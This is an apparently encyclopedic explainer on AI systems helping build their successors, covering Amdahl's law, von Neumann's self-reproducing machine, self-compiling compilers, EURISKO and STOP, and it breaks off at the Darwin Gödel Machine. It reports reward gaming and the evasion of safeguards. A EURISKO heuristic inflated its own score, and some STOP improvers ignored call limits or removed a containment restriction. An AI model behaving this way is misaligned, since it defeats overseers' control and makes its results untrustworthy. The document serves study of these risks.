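# Whether Early AI Systems Can Help Build Their Successors, and Which Designs Do It Best

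## What it means for an AI to help build the next one

An early AI system helps build its successor when it does part of the work of designing, training or testing a later AI system. "Early" means that the system can do some of this work but still needs people to do the rest. Mathematicians and computer scientists have discussed the possibility since the middle of the twentieth century. For most of that time it was purely theoretical, but by 2026 developers such as Anthropic and OpenAI routinely used their own models to write code and run experiments for the next ones. How useful this help is, and which designs help most, depend on what the work involves.

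### How developers make an AI system

A modern AI system has two parts. The base model is a neural network, in effect a very large mathematical formula, whose behaviour depends on billions of numbers called weights. The agent program is ordinary software that gives the base model tools, memory and a working loop, so that it can try something, look at the result and try again. Programmers write the agent program line by line, but a training procedure sets the weights. Developers write code that defines this procedure and the shape of the network, gather a huge body of data, and run the procedure on thousands of chips, often for weeks. The procedure adjusts the weights little by little to bring the network's outputs closer to the examples in the data. In a later stage, called reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks and the procedure strengthens behaviour that scores well. Throughout,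 developers test the model, compare it with earlier versions and decide what to change.

Much of the effort in building a model goes into finding changes worth making. A team with an idea for filtering out poor training text, for example, usually tries it on a small model first, because compute (the processing power for training, testing and running AI) is expensive. It uses the idea in the full-size run only if the small model improves. An AI can therefore help at many points without setting any of the new model's weights itself.

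*Toward an O*NET for AI R&D* (2026), from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, breaks AI research and development into more than sixty tasks. It is modelled on O*NET, a database that describes about 1,000 American occupations by their tasks, but in far too little detail to show what an AI researcher does. The tasks fall into six phases, which OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) lists. Deciding means choosing what to work on, what to continue and where to spend resources. Designing turns that choice into a research idea or an engineering specification, and building produces code and datasets. Running covers training and evaluation runs, the hardware they use and the servers that deliver a finished model to its users. It includes watching a training run and fixing it when it goes wrong. Analysing means working out what experiments and models show, and communicating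 means sharing findings, feedback and decisions with other people.

Epoch's staff also rated each task from 0, where AI adds nothing, to 5, where AI does the whole task with little or no human involvement. The ratings are their own judgements, and they concede that future AI might advance in ways that a list of human tasks would not cover.

The phases differ in how long they take and in how much of the work AI can do. Researchers interviewed for Epoch AI's *Interviewing AI researchers on automation of AI R&D* described a loop of hypothesis, experiment and result in which they form hypotheses quickly and spend most of their time on implementation. An AI that only implements can therefore take over many hours of work while people still choose the hypotheses. *ZGCM-1* (2026), which presents an open model for mathematics and search, rates AI's autonomy in the model's development on a five-level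 scale. It puts experimentation and deployment engineering at level 4, one short of full autonomy, and the design of the model's architecture and learning algorithm at level 2, where people specify the procedure and AI carries it out. These ratings are one team's opinion of its own workflow, but they agree with Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, which reports that the company's models match or beat skilled people at executing a well-specified experiment and still lag well behind them at choosing goals.

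OpenAI describes its research as a chain in which people must design an improvement, write evaluations to measure it, build the infrastructure to test it at scale, catch the bugs and merge the successful ideas into a core training run. A failure at any of these steps can hold up the rest, so weakness in one can cancel out strength in another.

### Good's argument and the seed AI

In 1965, the British mathematician I. J. Good made the classic argument about machines that design machines. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that "can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design machines better than people can, including machines better than itself. Good concluded that an "intelligence explosion" would follow and that the first ultraintelligent machine would be "the last invention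 that man need ever make". *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software* (Yampolskiy, 2015) reproduces the passage.

Good's definition does not contain the premise needed to get from one better machine to an intelligence explosion. The philosopher David Chalmers later supplied it. He argued that if an AI can produce a slightly more capable AI, which can produce another, and so on, the result after enough generations is superintelligence. As Yampolskiy reports, Chalmers's proof assumes a "proportionality thesis" that an increase in intelligence brings a proportionate increase in the capacity to design the next generation. If each generation is harder to design than the last, and the extra intelligence does not make up for the extra difficulty, the AIs' capabilities can level off at any point.

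Good's argument also doesn't cover early systems, because it begins with a machine that already outdoes every human being. The idea of a "seed AI" fills that gap. Its builders give it modest abilities and design it to improve itself, so that most of its eventual ability comes from its own later work. Alan Turing suggested something similar in 1950, when he proposed programming a child's mind and educating it instead of programming an adult's. Some critics reply that only a system with more than human ability could start such a process, which would make the seed useless at the stage when it is needed.

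In current practice, a company's researchers, existing models and computers together produce a new model, whereas both ideas involve a single machine working on itself. Yampolskiy classes this joint work as indirect recursive improvement, and Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, likewise hold that recursive improvement does not require one AI to rewrite itself. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) presents a mathematical model in which the whole research system improves, including its processes for training and evaluating successors. The model includes a delay between a gain in capability and the resulting speedup in research, because a better AI must be built and given to researchers before it can help them.

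### Copying an AI and producing a successor

An AI system is a set of files, mainly the weights and the agent program. Copying those files to another machine produces a system that can do exactly what the original can. Copying requires no understanding of how the system works. Yampolskiy lists instant duplication among software's advantages over human programmers.

Producing a successor means creating a system that did not exist before. An AI that started from code and data and trained a new model at least as capable as itself would have replicated itself in the demanding sense of the word. In intermediate cases, an AI may improve the agent program but leave the base model alone, so the new system has better tools and the same weights. That system is a real successor, but the base model still limits much of what it can do.

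Copies do help research indirectly, by adding labour. A thousand copies can try a thousand ideas at once, given enough compute to run them and test their ideas, but this doesn't make any of them better at research. Yampolskiy makes the same distinction for hardware, counting the acquisition of more memory as growth and the engineering of a faster kind of memory as an improvement in the system's means of improving.

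### Three claims about AI and AI research

Discussions of the subject often conflate three claims: that AI helps with AI research, that better AI helps more, and that the process sustains itself without people.

There is now plenty of evidence that AI assists research, including records of AI-written code, surveys of researchers and logs of the tasks they delegate. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers et al., 2026) reports on a July 2025 workshop at which participants from leading AI companies confirmed heavy everyday use. It also notes that some observers find this mundane, comparable to the arrival of modern programming languages or spreadsheets. The comparison is partly fair. A spreadsheet saves an accountant many hours, but a more powerful one may save hardly any more, because the accountant's remaining hours go to other work.

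Showing that better AI helps more requires keeping the task the same and changing the AI. Anthropic does this by asking each new model to speed up the same piece of training code. Between May 2025 and April 2026, the average speedup rose from about 3 times to about 52 times. This is good evidence that newer models are better at one kind of task, where the goal and the score are fixed in advance. It doesn't show whether they also choose better experiments, and Anthropic warns against reading the figure as a speedup of real training.

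Neither kind of evidence shows that the process will sustain itself. Toner and colleagues describe several possible futures that all begin with AI taking over a growing part of the work, so a chart of rising AI use in 2026 is consistent with any of them. In the "explosion" version, each gain in capability brings more automation, productivity rises tenfold and then a hundredfold, and bottlenecks disappear soon after they arise. In the "fizzle" version, automation also grows, but the research yields too little for the compute and other resources it uses, and capabilities level off early. In another version, AI never masters certain activities, such as conceiving whole research programmes, and these limit the speed of progress. In the last, the "expanding pie", people keep discovering that further progress requires new kinds of work that AI cannot yet do.

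People who expect fast progress and people who expect slow progress can each explain the other's evidence in their own terms. When a model fails at a task, those who expect fast progress attribute the failure to poor tools that someone will soon fix. When it succeeds, those who expect slow progress answer that the task was unusually easy to specify and mark, so the success is little evidence about the tasks that remain. Toner and colleagues conclude that new data may not settle the matter in advance. That seems right for data on how much AI takes part in the research, but data on how much research progress each improvement yields, and on whether that yield is rising or falling, would be more direct evidence.

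The claim that the process sustains itself without people also combines two separate conditions. Research could run without people and still slow down, as it does in the fizzle. It could also speed up from one generation to the next with people still involved. In one future that Anthropic describes, efficiency gains compound while humans continue to set directions and judge results. Gains compound when each improvement contributes more than enough to offset the added difficulty of the next. The ratio of that contribution to the added difficulty is called the recursive reproduction number. People can take part at any point in this loop as long as they don't hold up the work.

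In the Google DeepMind report *From AGI to ASI*, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) consider it plausible that AI already improves the training data for later models. They add that friction usually slows such growth into an S-shaped curve, and that nobody knows where the slowdown would begin for AI research. On present evidence, AI assists AI research, and better AI assists it more on some well-defined tasks, but it is still unknown whether the process could sustain itself.

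### Amdahl's law

The main reason why a large amount of help can produce a modest overall gain is a piece of arithmetic that computer engineers call Amdahl's law. Take a job that lasts one unit of time. Let p be the share of that time which goes to work that AI can speed up, and let s be the factor by which AI speeds it up. The rest of the work still takes 1 − p, while the accelerated part shrinks to p/s. Dividing the old time by the new gives the overall speedup:

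S = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

Suppose a research project takes 50 working days, with 40 spent on coding and routine experiments and 10 on choosing the question and judging the results, so p is 0.8. If AI makes the coding and experiments 10 times faster, they take 4 days and the whole project takes 14, an overall speedup of about 3.6. If AI makes them 100 times faster, the project takes 10.4 days, an overall speedup of 4.8. Even if they took no time, the other 10 days would remain, so the overall speedup can never exceed 5.

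Before AI arrived, choosing and judging took a fifth of the project's time. Now that the project takes 14 days, they take more than two thirds. Anthropic reports a similar shift in its own work, where human code review became a bottleneck once AI was producing so much of the code. Waiting for compute is also a slow part, since faster programming does not shorten a training run that needs three weeks on the available chips.

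Under the formula, a successor that raises p from 0.8 to 0.95, with s still at 10, would give a speedup of 6.9, more than infinitely fast coding could achieve with p at 0.8. Extra copies of an AI mostly raise s, whereas an AI that learns to choose good experiments raises p. Much of the dispute over an intelligence explosion is therefore about whether p keeps climbing towards 1 or stops rising.

Amdahl's law has limits as a model of research. It measures p in time, so counting automated tasks can overstate p if the few that remain take the longest. It also assumes that the job stays the same, but researchers who can run experiments more easily tend to run more of them, and the additional results may be worth having even if the project finishes no sooner.

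### What to ask of each case

Machines have helped make other machines in very different ways, from programs that translate themselves to agents that run experiments, but we can ask the same questions about all of them.

Anyone who claims that an AI helped build its successor should specify which phase of the work it did, since writing code that someone requested and deciding what to build are different achievements. They should also say who did the rest, because a person who picked the problem, wrote the test or paid for the compute may have done the part that determined how fast the work went.

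An AI that can test a thousand changes gains little without a reliable way to tell which ones are improvements. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026), a survey of 1,250 papers, ranks the ways of checking results from strongest (formal verifiers) to weakest (a system's assessment of its own output). It finds that the stronger the check, the more improvement AI systems have demonstrated.

One improvement doesn't always make the next one easier. Yampolskiy gives the example of a program that rewrites other programs to run faster and is then run on its own code. The first pass might make it 20% faster and the second 3%. After a few more passes, it can't make itself any faster.

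## Von Neumann's self-reproducing machine and compilers that compile themselves

In the 1940s, the mathematician John von Neumann asked whether a machine could build another machine at least as complicated as itself. He answered in detail in lectures at the University of Illinois in December 1949, which appear in *Theory of Self-Reproducing Automata*, edited by Arthur Burks after von Neumann's death. His theory is about machines made of physical parts, but it separates the tasks of reproduction clearly enough to show which of them a present-day AI can do.

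### The puzzle

Von Neumann began with two observations that seem equally obvious but contradict each other. Living things produce offspring as complicated as themselves, and over the course of evolution their descendants have become much more complicated. Machines, however, seem to make things simpler than themselves, as a machine tool does when it makes parts. There is a general reason to expect this, because a machine must contain a complete description of whatever it builds, plus rules for building it, and so should be more complicated than its product. If that were always true, each generation of machines would be simpler than the last, a tendency von Neumann called "degenerative".

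By "complication" he meant roughly how difficult a machine's tasks are, not how intricate its construction is. He admitted that he couldn't measure it.

To make the question precise, von Neumann chose about a dozen kinds of simple part, such as rigid girders, muscles that contract, organs that weld or cut, and switches that perform logic. He imagined an unlimited supply of them floating around the machine. The choice of parts matters because starting with parts as capable as whole organisms would assume the answer, while starting with single atoms would turn the problem into one of chemistry. Later, at the suggestion of the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam, he replaced the floating parts with a grid of square cells, each in one of a small number of states.

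A machine on the grid can't contain its own cell-by-cell description, because the description is larger than the machine. Suppose a machine fills a rectangle of 100 by 100 cells. Its description must give the state of each of those 10,000 cells, plus six numbers for the rectangle's size and position, with a punctuation mark after every number. Even if each number and each mark takes only one cell, the description needs 20,012 cells, about twice as many as the machine has.

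### One description, used twice

Von Neumann put the description outside the machine, on a tape attached to it, and divided the work among three units, none of which can reproduce by itself. The constructor, A, reads a description and builds whatever it describes. The copier, B, duplicates a tape without interpreting it. The controller, C, switches on the other two in the right order.

Write φ(X) for the tape that describes a machine X. Reproduction begins with the three units and a tape that describes them:

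(A + B + C) + φ(A + B + C)

1. The copier turns the one tape into two.
2. The constructor reads one of the tapes, using it up in the process, and builds a new A + B + C.
3. The controller attaches the remaining tape to the new machine and cuts the pair loose.

The offspring is the same as the original, including its tape. In this version the parent ends up without a tape, but making an extra copy of the tape in the first step solves that.

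The constructor follows the tape as instructions, while the copier only duplicates its marks. This double use prevents an infinite regress. If a description had to include a description of itself, it would also have to include a description of that description, and so on. Von Neumann's tape describes only the three units, and the offspring gets its own tape by copying. A copier of fixed size can duplicate a tape of any length, and von Neumann identified copying as the step that breaks the rule that a maker must be more complicated than its product.

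He also explained why the copier works from a tape, which stays unchanged during copying, instead of examining the machine directly. To examine the machine, the copier would have to probe each part and observe the reaction. Probing one part of a working machine might set off others, which would change the original while it was being copied.

Living cells do something similar, with DNA as the tape. One set of molecules copies the DNA, and another reads it to make proteins. The biologist Sydney Brenner described von Neumann's three units in a Web of Stories interview about the history of DNA.

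*From Idea to Reality*, a history of early work on self-reproducing machines, reports that the grid version needs about 200,000 cells for one machine and its tape, far more than a 1950s computer could simulate. Pesavento (1995) presented the first implementation, with some simplifications, in *von Neumann's Self-Reproducing Machine*. The design leaves out fuel, energy and repair, so it shows that self-reproduction is logically possible but gives little information about the resources it would require.

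### How offspring gain a new ability

Suppose that someone adds a description of a fourth unit, D, to the tape. D can be any machine at all, and the parent doesn't have one:

(A + B + C) + φ(A + B + C + D) → (A + B + C + D) + φ(A + B + C + D)

The offspring can do something its parent can't, and because its tape describes D, its own offspring will have D as well. If someone had instead welded D onto the parent without changing the tape, the next generation would not have inherited it.

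Random damage to the parent's constructor, copier or controller usually stops it from reproducing properly. A random change to the part of the tape that describes those units usually makes the offspring sterile. But if the change is in the description of D, the offspring has an altered D and passes it on. *From Idea to Reality* quotes the physicist Freeman Dyson, who thought that later discoveries about evolution had tended to confirm von Neumann's account. Organisms can become more complex through changes in their genetic instructions, without redesigning the basic biochemistry.

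Von Neumann's machine can build anything that someone can describe to it, but it doesn't work out what D should be. In the example, a person designed D and wrote its description. In evolution, random mutation produces the changes, and survival determines which ones last.

Reproduction and heritable mutation don't always lead to greater complexity either, as the mathematician Nils Aall Barricelli found in the early 1950s. In his first simulations, done by hand on graph paper, numbers copied themselves along a strip of squares and changed when two copies landed on the same square. The numbers adapted to their surroundings and became stable, but Barricelli complained that they would never become more than plain numbers. He changed the rules so that a number could reproduce only with help from another nearby. In computer runs under the new rules, numbers formed groups that reproduced together,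 repaired themselves and sometimes acted as parasites on other groups.

### The threshold of complexity

Von Neumann concluded that machines below some minimum size can build only machines simpler than themselves, but that a suitably arranged machine above that size can build one that is equally or more complicated, and the process can become "explosive". He said he had no good estimate of the minimum, but guessed that it was in the millions of parts, assuming one or two dozen kinds of simple part.

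The threshold is less well established than the self-reproducing machine. Von Neumann showed how to build the machine, but he inferred the threshold from it, and its value depends on how one defines a part. He separately asked whether machines could go on to build increasingly complicated and efficient ones, and wrote that a useful answer would require a clearer definition of efficiency. *Von Neumann and Natural Selection*, a set of university lecture notes, stresses that this growth in complexity was his real interest.

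Von Neumann's design suggests that a machine's ability to reproduce depends more on how its parts are organised than on how many it has. A machine with a constructor that can follow any description, and a copier for the descriptions, needs only a longer tape to produce a more complicated offspring.

Hall (2007), in *Self-improving AI*, asked whether learning has a similar threshold, a level of ability at which a program can improve itself without limit. He distinguished this from the ability to make an equal. If people built an AI as intelligent as a person, that AI could presumably build another like itself, but it would not follow that people or the AI could keep improving indefinitely. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) argues that self-improvement can compound only in a system capable of a certain kind of self-reference.

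### What a neural network's weights leave out

A neural network's weights resemble von Neumann's tape in that any computer can copy them exactly. Evaluators test whether models can copy themselves, which is a different ability from improving on the original.

The resemblance ends when someone tries to add a D. Von Neumann's tape uses a known code, so an engineer can write in the description of a new unit. A model's weights have no separate passage for programming or research judgement. Each ability depends on a great many numbers at once, and nobody knows which to change to make the model a better researcher. A participant in the online discussion *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Relevant in the Deep Learning Paradigm?* concedes that a model would find it hard to edit its own weights, but says it has many other ways to improve its reasoning.

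The training recipe, which consists of the code, data and settings for a run, is the description that developers edit. After they change it, a new training run serves as the constructor. Most of the recipe lies outside the weights. A model trained on machine learning papers can write training code, so its weights contain some of the know-how, but they don't contain the developer's own code and full dataset, or the unpublished failures from which the developer's researchers learned what to avoid.

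Von Neumann's design also leaves out compute. He gave his machine free parts and ignored energy, but AI developers must pay for chips and electricity. The AI counterpart of his three units is therefore a whole research organisation.

The rule about inheritance also applies to AI models. Suppose that during a task, a model works out a good way to spot a failing training run. Like a D welded onto the parent, this method won't pass to the successor unless someone adds it to the training code, the agent program or the training data. Training data can also pass on traits that nobody chose.

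### A compiler that compiles its own source

For decades, programmers have used compilers to build the next versions of those same compilers. A compiler translates source code, which people write, into machine code, which a processor can run. An optimising compiler also rearranges the machine code to make it run faster. Many compilers are written in the language they translate, so they can compile themselves.

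Suppose an old compiler, C₀, takes 100 seconds to compile a compiler's source code. A programmer writes new source code for the compiler, S, with an optimisation that makes compiled programs run 20% faster. Assume that performing the optimisation adds no noticeable time to compilation.

1. C₀ compiles S and produces C₁. C₁ can apply the new optimisation to other programs, but C₀ could not apply it to C₁, so C₁ still needs 100 seconds.
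2. C₁ compiles S and produces C₂. This time the compiler's own machine code gets the optimisation, and C₂ does the same job in about 83 seconds.
3. C₂ compiles S and produces C₃, which is identical to C₂.

The third step achieves nothing because C₁ and C₂ are both translations of S. One is faster, but they give the same output for the same input. Given S, they must produce the same machine code, and so must every later version. Compiler developers therefore compare C₂ with C₃, since a difference usually means a bug.

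In *Recursion, Magic* (2008), Eliezer Yudkowsky traced the stall to the compiler's purpose. An optimising compiler is meant to make a program run faster without changing what it does. When it compiles itself, the new version therefore applies the same optimisations as the old one, only faster.

Yudkowsky also considered an exception. Some compilers might have more possible optimisations to try than they have time for. A faster version would get through more of them before its time ran out, so its output would differ from the previous version's. Suppose the first round makes the compiler 20% faster, and the extra speed yields extra optimisation in proportion. The second version is then 24% faster than the original and the third 24.8%. Each added gain is a fifth of the one before:

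0.2 + 0.04 + 0.008 + … = 0.2 / (1 − 0.2) = 0.25

The compiler can never become more than 25% faster. More generally, if the first gain is g and each later gain is k times the one before, the total is g / (1 − k) for any k below 1. If k is 1 or more, the total has no limit. Yudkowsky called the assumption of proportional gains unrealistic, but the example shows that a program can find a new improvement in every round and its speed can still level off. The ratio k is similar in role to the recursive reproduction number in AI research.

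A compiler can also use new information from outside. A reader of Yudkowsky's essay pointed out that Microsoft's C++ compilers can record how a program behaves when people run it, then use the record to decide what to optimise. The reader called the speedups worthwhile but modest.

### Chiang's argument and the reply

In a 2021 *New Yorker* essay, *Why Computers Won't Make Themselves Smarter*, the science fiction writer Ted Chiang used compilers to argue against an intelligence explosion. A compiler can gain something by compiling itself, he wrote, but further gains depend on a person writing a better compiler. He expected AI self-improvement to stall in the same way, even with extra speed. Running an AI as able as an average programmer a hundred times faster for a year, he argued, would be like locking that programmer in a room for a century with one assignment.

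The blog post *Self-hosted Compilers and Bootstrapped AI* likens compilers that compile themselves to models that learn from earlier models' output. Under some conditions, the comparison is exact. *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* (2026) points out that if developers train a successor only to reproduce its predecessor's outputs, perfect training yields the predecessor again, which is the neural-network version of C₃. Generating more text from the old model doesn't make the successor better than its predecessor, because nothing in the procedure defines what a better model would be.

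The usual reply to Chiang is that a compiler cannot propose a new optimisation. The programmer thought of the one in S, and the compiler only applied it. A research system can suggest a change to the training code, test it and keep it if the new model scores better, so the successor can differ in what it does as well as in how fast it runs. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) gives two early examples. AI found better algorithms for training neural networks and a more efficient way to multiply matrices, which is most of the arithmetic in a neural network. AI can also write the compiler, as agents did mostly on their own in Carlini's *We Tasked Claude-4.6-Opus Using Agent Teams to Build a C Compiler* (2026). But programmers have written C compilers for half a century, so this is better evidence that AI can build a known kind of program than that it can invent optimisations.

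The reply is right that a research system need not stall for the reason a compiler does, but it could still stall because each gain contributes too little to the next. Yudkowsky's time-limited compiler levels off at 25% for this reason, even though it finds something new in every round. The same could happen to an AI that proposes its own changes. A faster way to multiply matrices speeds up training, but it may do little to help anyone find the next improvement. Sienicki and Sienicki warn that a better component does not necessarily make the system better at research in general. In a comment on *Sustained Strong Recursion*, Yudkowsky expected most AIs not to take off, and thought that a process feeding on its own output could stall for a very long time if that output was flat or bounded.

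*Why Computers Probably Will Make Themselves Smarter*, a blogger's reply to Chiang, makes a different objection. Chiang had asked how someone with an IQ of 300 would produce someone with an IQ of 350. The blogger suggests aiming for 301 and repeating the step fifty times. The flaw is that small improvements can continue forever and still have a limit, as with the time-limited compiler, which never gets past 25%. The blogger's stronger point is that developers have made models much more capable by adding compute, without understanding the resulting networks. That answers Chiang's doubt that anyone could improve an intelligent system without knowing how it works. But somebody has to build and pay for the extra chips, so this route depends on money and factories as well as on the AI's abilities.

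Even if Chiang is right that self-improvement will stall, it might stall only after large gains. With a first gain of 20%, the process levels off at three times its starting point if k is 0.9, and at 21 times if k is 0.99. Both gains are finite, but a 21-fold increase in the productivity of AI research would matter a great deal.

The historical record supported Chiang's view for a long time. Hall describes a widespread belief among AI researchers that unlimited self-improvement is a "bootstrap fallacy", based on decades of learning programs that stopped improving, including EURISKO, which edited its own methods. Hall accepted this record but thought that science was a counterexample. Individual scientists have limited memories and die, yet the scientific community keeps improving its own methods and shows no obvious upper limit. He inferred that if people could build a machine with human-level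 intelligence, they could build one that does the work of the whole community. Early AI systems fall short of that, but they can now work alongside the scientists in the community Hall had in mind.

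## Programs that rewrite their own code, from EURISKO to the Darwin Gödel Machine

A compiler can apply an optimisation but can't come up with a new one. EURISKO, which the computer scientist Douglas Lenat conceived in 1976, could propose changes to its own rules, test them and keep those that worked, but it ran into other problems. Since 2023, researchers have built programs of the same general kind around language models, with better results.

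A program that rewrites itself may become better at its task, such as fixing bugs, without becoming better at rewriting programs. Yampolskiy counts a system as recursively self-improving only if it "gets better at getting better", and in 2015 he knew of no working example. He follows Yudkowsky in calling a process non-recursive when one component makes all the improvements and a different one receives them.

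### How EURISKO edited its own heuristics

EURISKO grew out of AM, Lenat's earlier program for exploring mathematics. AM started with about a hundred concepts from elementary set theory and 250 heuristics, which are rules of thumb for choosing what to try next. Lenat reported in *Automated Theory Formation in Mathematics* that AM rediscovered hundreds of familiar concepts within an hour, including the natural numbers and arithmetic. It also rediscovered the theorem that every whole number above 1 has a unique factorisation into primes. But AM stopped making progress when it reached new fields, because it could not produce powerful new heuristics suited to them. Haase (1987), in *Discovery Systems*, recalled that AM had made superintelligent machines seem achievable, but "no generation of automated super-mathematicians appeared".

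Lenat's solution was to make heuristics another subject for the program to explore. His 1983 paper *EURISKO* describes how the program stored each heuristic as a "unit", a record divided into named slots. One slot held a quick test of whether the heuristic might be relevant, another held a slower test of whether it was, and others held the actions to take. Further slots recorded its running time, origin and "Worth", a score from 0 to 1,000. Mathematical concepts had the same format, so a heuristic that could modify a concept could also modify a heuristic.

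One of EURISKO's rules was to generalise any operation that had often succeeded. The heuristic H12 had, so EURISKO made a variant that joined the conditions in H12's quick test for relevance with OR instead of AND. The variant passed the quick test much more often, but it was no more often truly relevant. EURISKO deleted it and wrote several new heuristics, each of which would have prevented the mistake. One of them, never to replace AND with OR in a heuristic's conditions, became permanent after a trial period.

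### The Traveller tournaments

EURISKO's best-known success was in the war game Traveller Trillion Credit Squadron, in which players design fleets of spaceships on an imaginary budget and fight with them. The rules filled more than a hundred pages. Each ship had about 50 adjustable parameters and a fleet could contain up to 100 designs, so there were far too many combinations to search one by one.

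Lenat added 146 units by hand to describe the game. EURISKO then altered fleets at random, simulated battles between them and looked for differences between winners and losers. It turned those differences into design rules, such as preferring more armour, which guided later alterations. Most human players entered about 20 large ships, each with one enormous gun. EURISKO's fleet for the 1981 national tournament had 96 ships, most of them small, slow and heavily armoured, with many small weapons. In a typical battle, it lost about 15 ships in the first exchange of fire and destroyed 5, and the enemy had no ships left after the fifth exchange.

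EURISKO won the tournament, and the organisers changed the rules. It won again in 1982, with a fleet of fast ships that had no armour. The new rules made many of its old designs useless or illegal, but most of its general heuristics still worked, including the rule that the best choice is usually nearly, but not quite, the most extreme one. This is fairly good evidence that EURISKO had found one good fleet and also become better at designing fleets.

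But EURISKO had Lenat's help. It ran for 1,300 hours, and after every 12 hours or so he deleted heuristics he thought were bad and rewarded ones he liked. He credited himself with 60% of the win and the program with 40%, and wrote that neither could have won alone.

The game also suited the method unusually well because the simulation used the same rules as the tournament, so EURISKO could exploit details of the rules that had nothing to do with real warfare. For example, a hit on a ship's crew cut the crew to the next lower power of ten. EURISKO designed ships that needed 99 people and gave them 101, so the first hit left 100, which was still enough to run the ship.

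### Why EURISKO stalled

*Why AM and Eurisko Appear to Work* (Lenat and Brown, 1984) traced both programs' successes and difficulties to the way they represented ideas. AM made new concepts by altering short pieces of code in Lisp, a programming language with close ties to mathematics. A small change to a mathematical function in Lisp often produces another meaningful function. For example, requiring both inputs of a multiplication function to be the same number turns it into a squaring function. AM's high success rate therefore owed a lot to Lisp.

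Heuristics have no such relationship to Lisp. When Lenat applied the same kinds of change to heuristics written as blocks of Lisp code, the results were almost always useless or worse. Dividing heuristics into slots helped, because each slot held a small, predictable kind of code, and changing it usually produced another meaningful rule. EURISKO occasionally added slots, but people had designed most of the format, and with it had done much of the work of making good changes easy to find.

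Even with the new format, progress was slow. In about 500 hours on mathematics, EURISKO considered a thousand new concepts and found 200 interesting ones. Of these, 11 were valuable new heuristics, but none was a powerful heuristic specific to set theory or number theory. Lenat had also stored the program's control loop as units so that EURISKO could improve it, but he reported that its changes to the loop "always resulted in bugs". He compared a large program to a structure in unstable equilibrium, which almost any random change will upset.

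EURISKO's scoring system was another weakness. One new heuristic quickly reached a Worth of 999, almost the maximum. Lenat found that it was adding its own name to the list of discoverers whenever the program made a valuable conjecture. Heuristics could edit any part of the program, including any safeguard, so Lenat finally had to put a small amount of code where the rest of the program couldn't change it.

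This explanation for the stall is plausible, but it comes mainly from the programs' creator. Tom Dietterich, a computer scientist at Oregon State University, called AM a methodological failure because nobody had run follow-up studies to find out why it succeeded or failed.

### The Gödel machine

In 2003 Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed the Gödel machine, a program that searches for mathematical proofs about its own code and rewrites that code only after proving that the rewrite will give higher expected utility than leaving it alone. Such proofs are rarely available. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, give the example of adding a testing tool to a coding agent. The tool might help the agent or confuse it, depending on the task and how the base model was trained, and no known theory predicts a language model's behaviour precisely enough to tell which in advance. Yampolskiy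 notes that searching through every possible program for one with a proof would take an infeasible amount of computation. He also reports Nivel and Thórisson's view that experiment is the only practical way for a program to reprogram itself.

### Seed AI and trained neural networks

Early descriptions of seed AI assumed that people would deliberately design the system in readable source code with separate modules. The AI would understand this code well enough to improve it without changing its own goals. *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Relevant in the Deep Learning Paradigm?* objects that trained neural networks, whose weights nobody can edit in this way, meet none of these requirements. The post doubts that even advanced interpretability tools would allow the kind of editing possible in well-written software.

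The usual reply is that an AI can leave the weights alone and edit the training code, the data-collection code or the agent program. It doesn't need access to everything, because it can improve one part or write a separate program to help it.

The reply succeeds, but two difficulties remain. Changes to the training code don't affect the model until somebody pays for another training run, and the post argues that this cost would limit the speed of any feedback loop. Changing only the agent program is much cheaper, but an AI that can improve only some parts of its design may progress quickly at first and then slow down, because it still depends on the parts it can't change. The language-model systems below all edit only the agent program.

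### STOP, an improver that improves itself

Zelikman, Lorch and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Taught Optimizer (STOP)*, wrote a short program called an improver. The improver receives a piece of code and a way of scoring it, asks a language model for better versions, scores them and returns the best. In symbols:

s′ = I(u, s, L)

Here I is the improver, s is the original code, u is the scoring function, L is the language model and s′ is the new code. Since the improver is itself a piece of code, it can work on itself if there is a way to score improvers. Zelikman and colleagues scored an improver by the average quality of the code it produced on a set of tasks. If û is that average, each round is:

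Iₜ = Iₜ₋₁(û, Iₜ₋₁, L)

In words, the current improver takes its own code and û as inputs, and its output becomes the next improver.

The main task was a puzzle in which the code received labeled strings of ten bits and had to predict the labels of new strings. Each label showed whether a hidden subset of the string's bits contained an odd or even number of ones, but some labels were wrong. With GPT-4 as the language model, the average score on fresh puzzles started at about 61% and rose over one to three rounds of self-improvement.

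With the weaker GPT-3.5, the starting score was higher, at about 65%, but self-improvement lowered the average. Only 3 of 25 runs gained at least 3%. A third model, Mixtral, also got worse, though more gradually. GPT-3.5's ideas were generally reasonable, but its code for them was often wrong or too simple. For example, it sometimes suggested replacing random strings in the code, which did little harm to a short solution but could ruin the improver. These results resemble the threshold von Neumann expected, below which each machine builds something worse than itself. Three models are too few to locate such a threshold, but the model's programming ability clearly mattered in STOP.

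GPT-4's improver got better at improving other programs. Zelikman and colleagues tested an improver from the fourth round on five new tasks without changing it further. It beat the original improver on all five, but by very different amounts. On 3-SAT, a standard logic problem, the score rose from 21.2% to 75.1%. On a version of the quadratic assignment problem, which involves deciding where to place facilities, it rose only from 20.6% to 22.1%.

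It is less clear whether the system also became better at improving itself. STOP selects improvers by how well they do on tasks, and Zelikman and colleagues point out that an improver that does better on tasks is not necessarily better at rewriting its own code. Within a run, scores did not always rise from one round to the next. The average could also have risen because the system had more attempts, since even an unchanged improver might find something better on a third try.

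Zelikman and colleagues say that STOP is not full recursive self-improvement because the base model stayed the same. GPT-4 mostly proposed search methods already familiar in computer science, such as keeping several of the best candidates at once or combining parts of good ones, though some were new as ways of organising calls to a language model. Later rounds could combine these methods better, but they couldn't give GPT-4 knowledge it lacked.

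STOP also had trouble keeping its goals while it changed, the last requirement for a seed AI. When Zelikman and colleagues did not strictly enforce limits on the number of language model calls, improvers that ignored the limits scored better and so were more likely to be kept. Out of 10,000 attempts to improve the original program, 0.42% removed a restriction meant to contain the code, and a written warning did not reduce the rate. In another case, a flaw in the scoring code let a program achieve an "accuracy" of more than 1,000%.

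### The Darwin Gödel Machine

The Darwin Gödel Machine replaces the Gödel machine's proofs with tests. It begins with a coding agent that has a base model and two tools, one for running commands and one for viewing or overwriting whole files. Each iteration has four steps:

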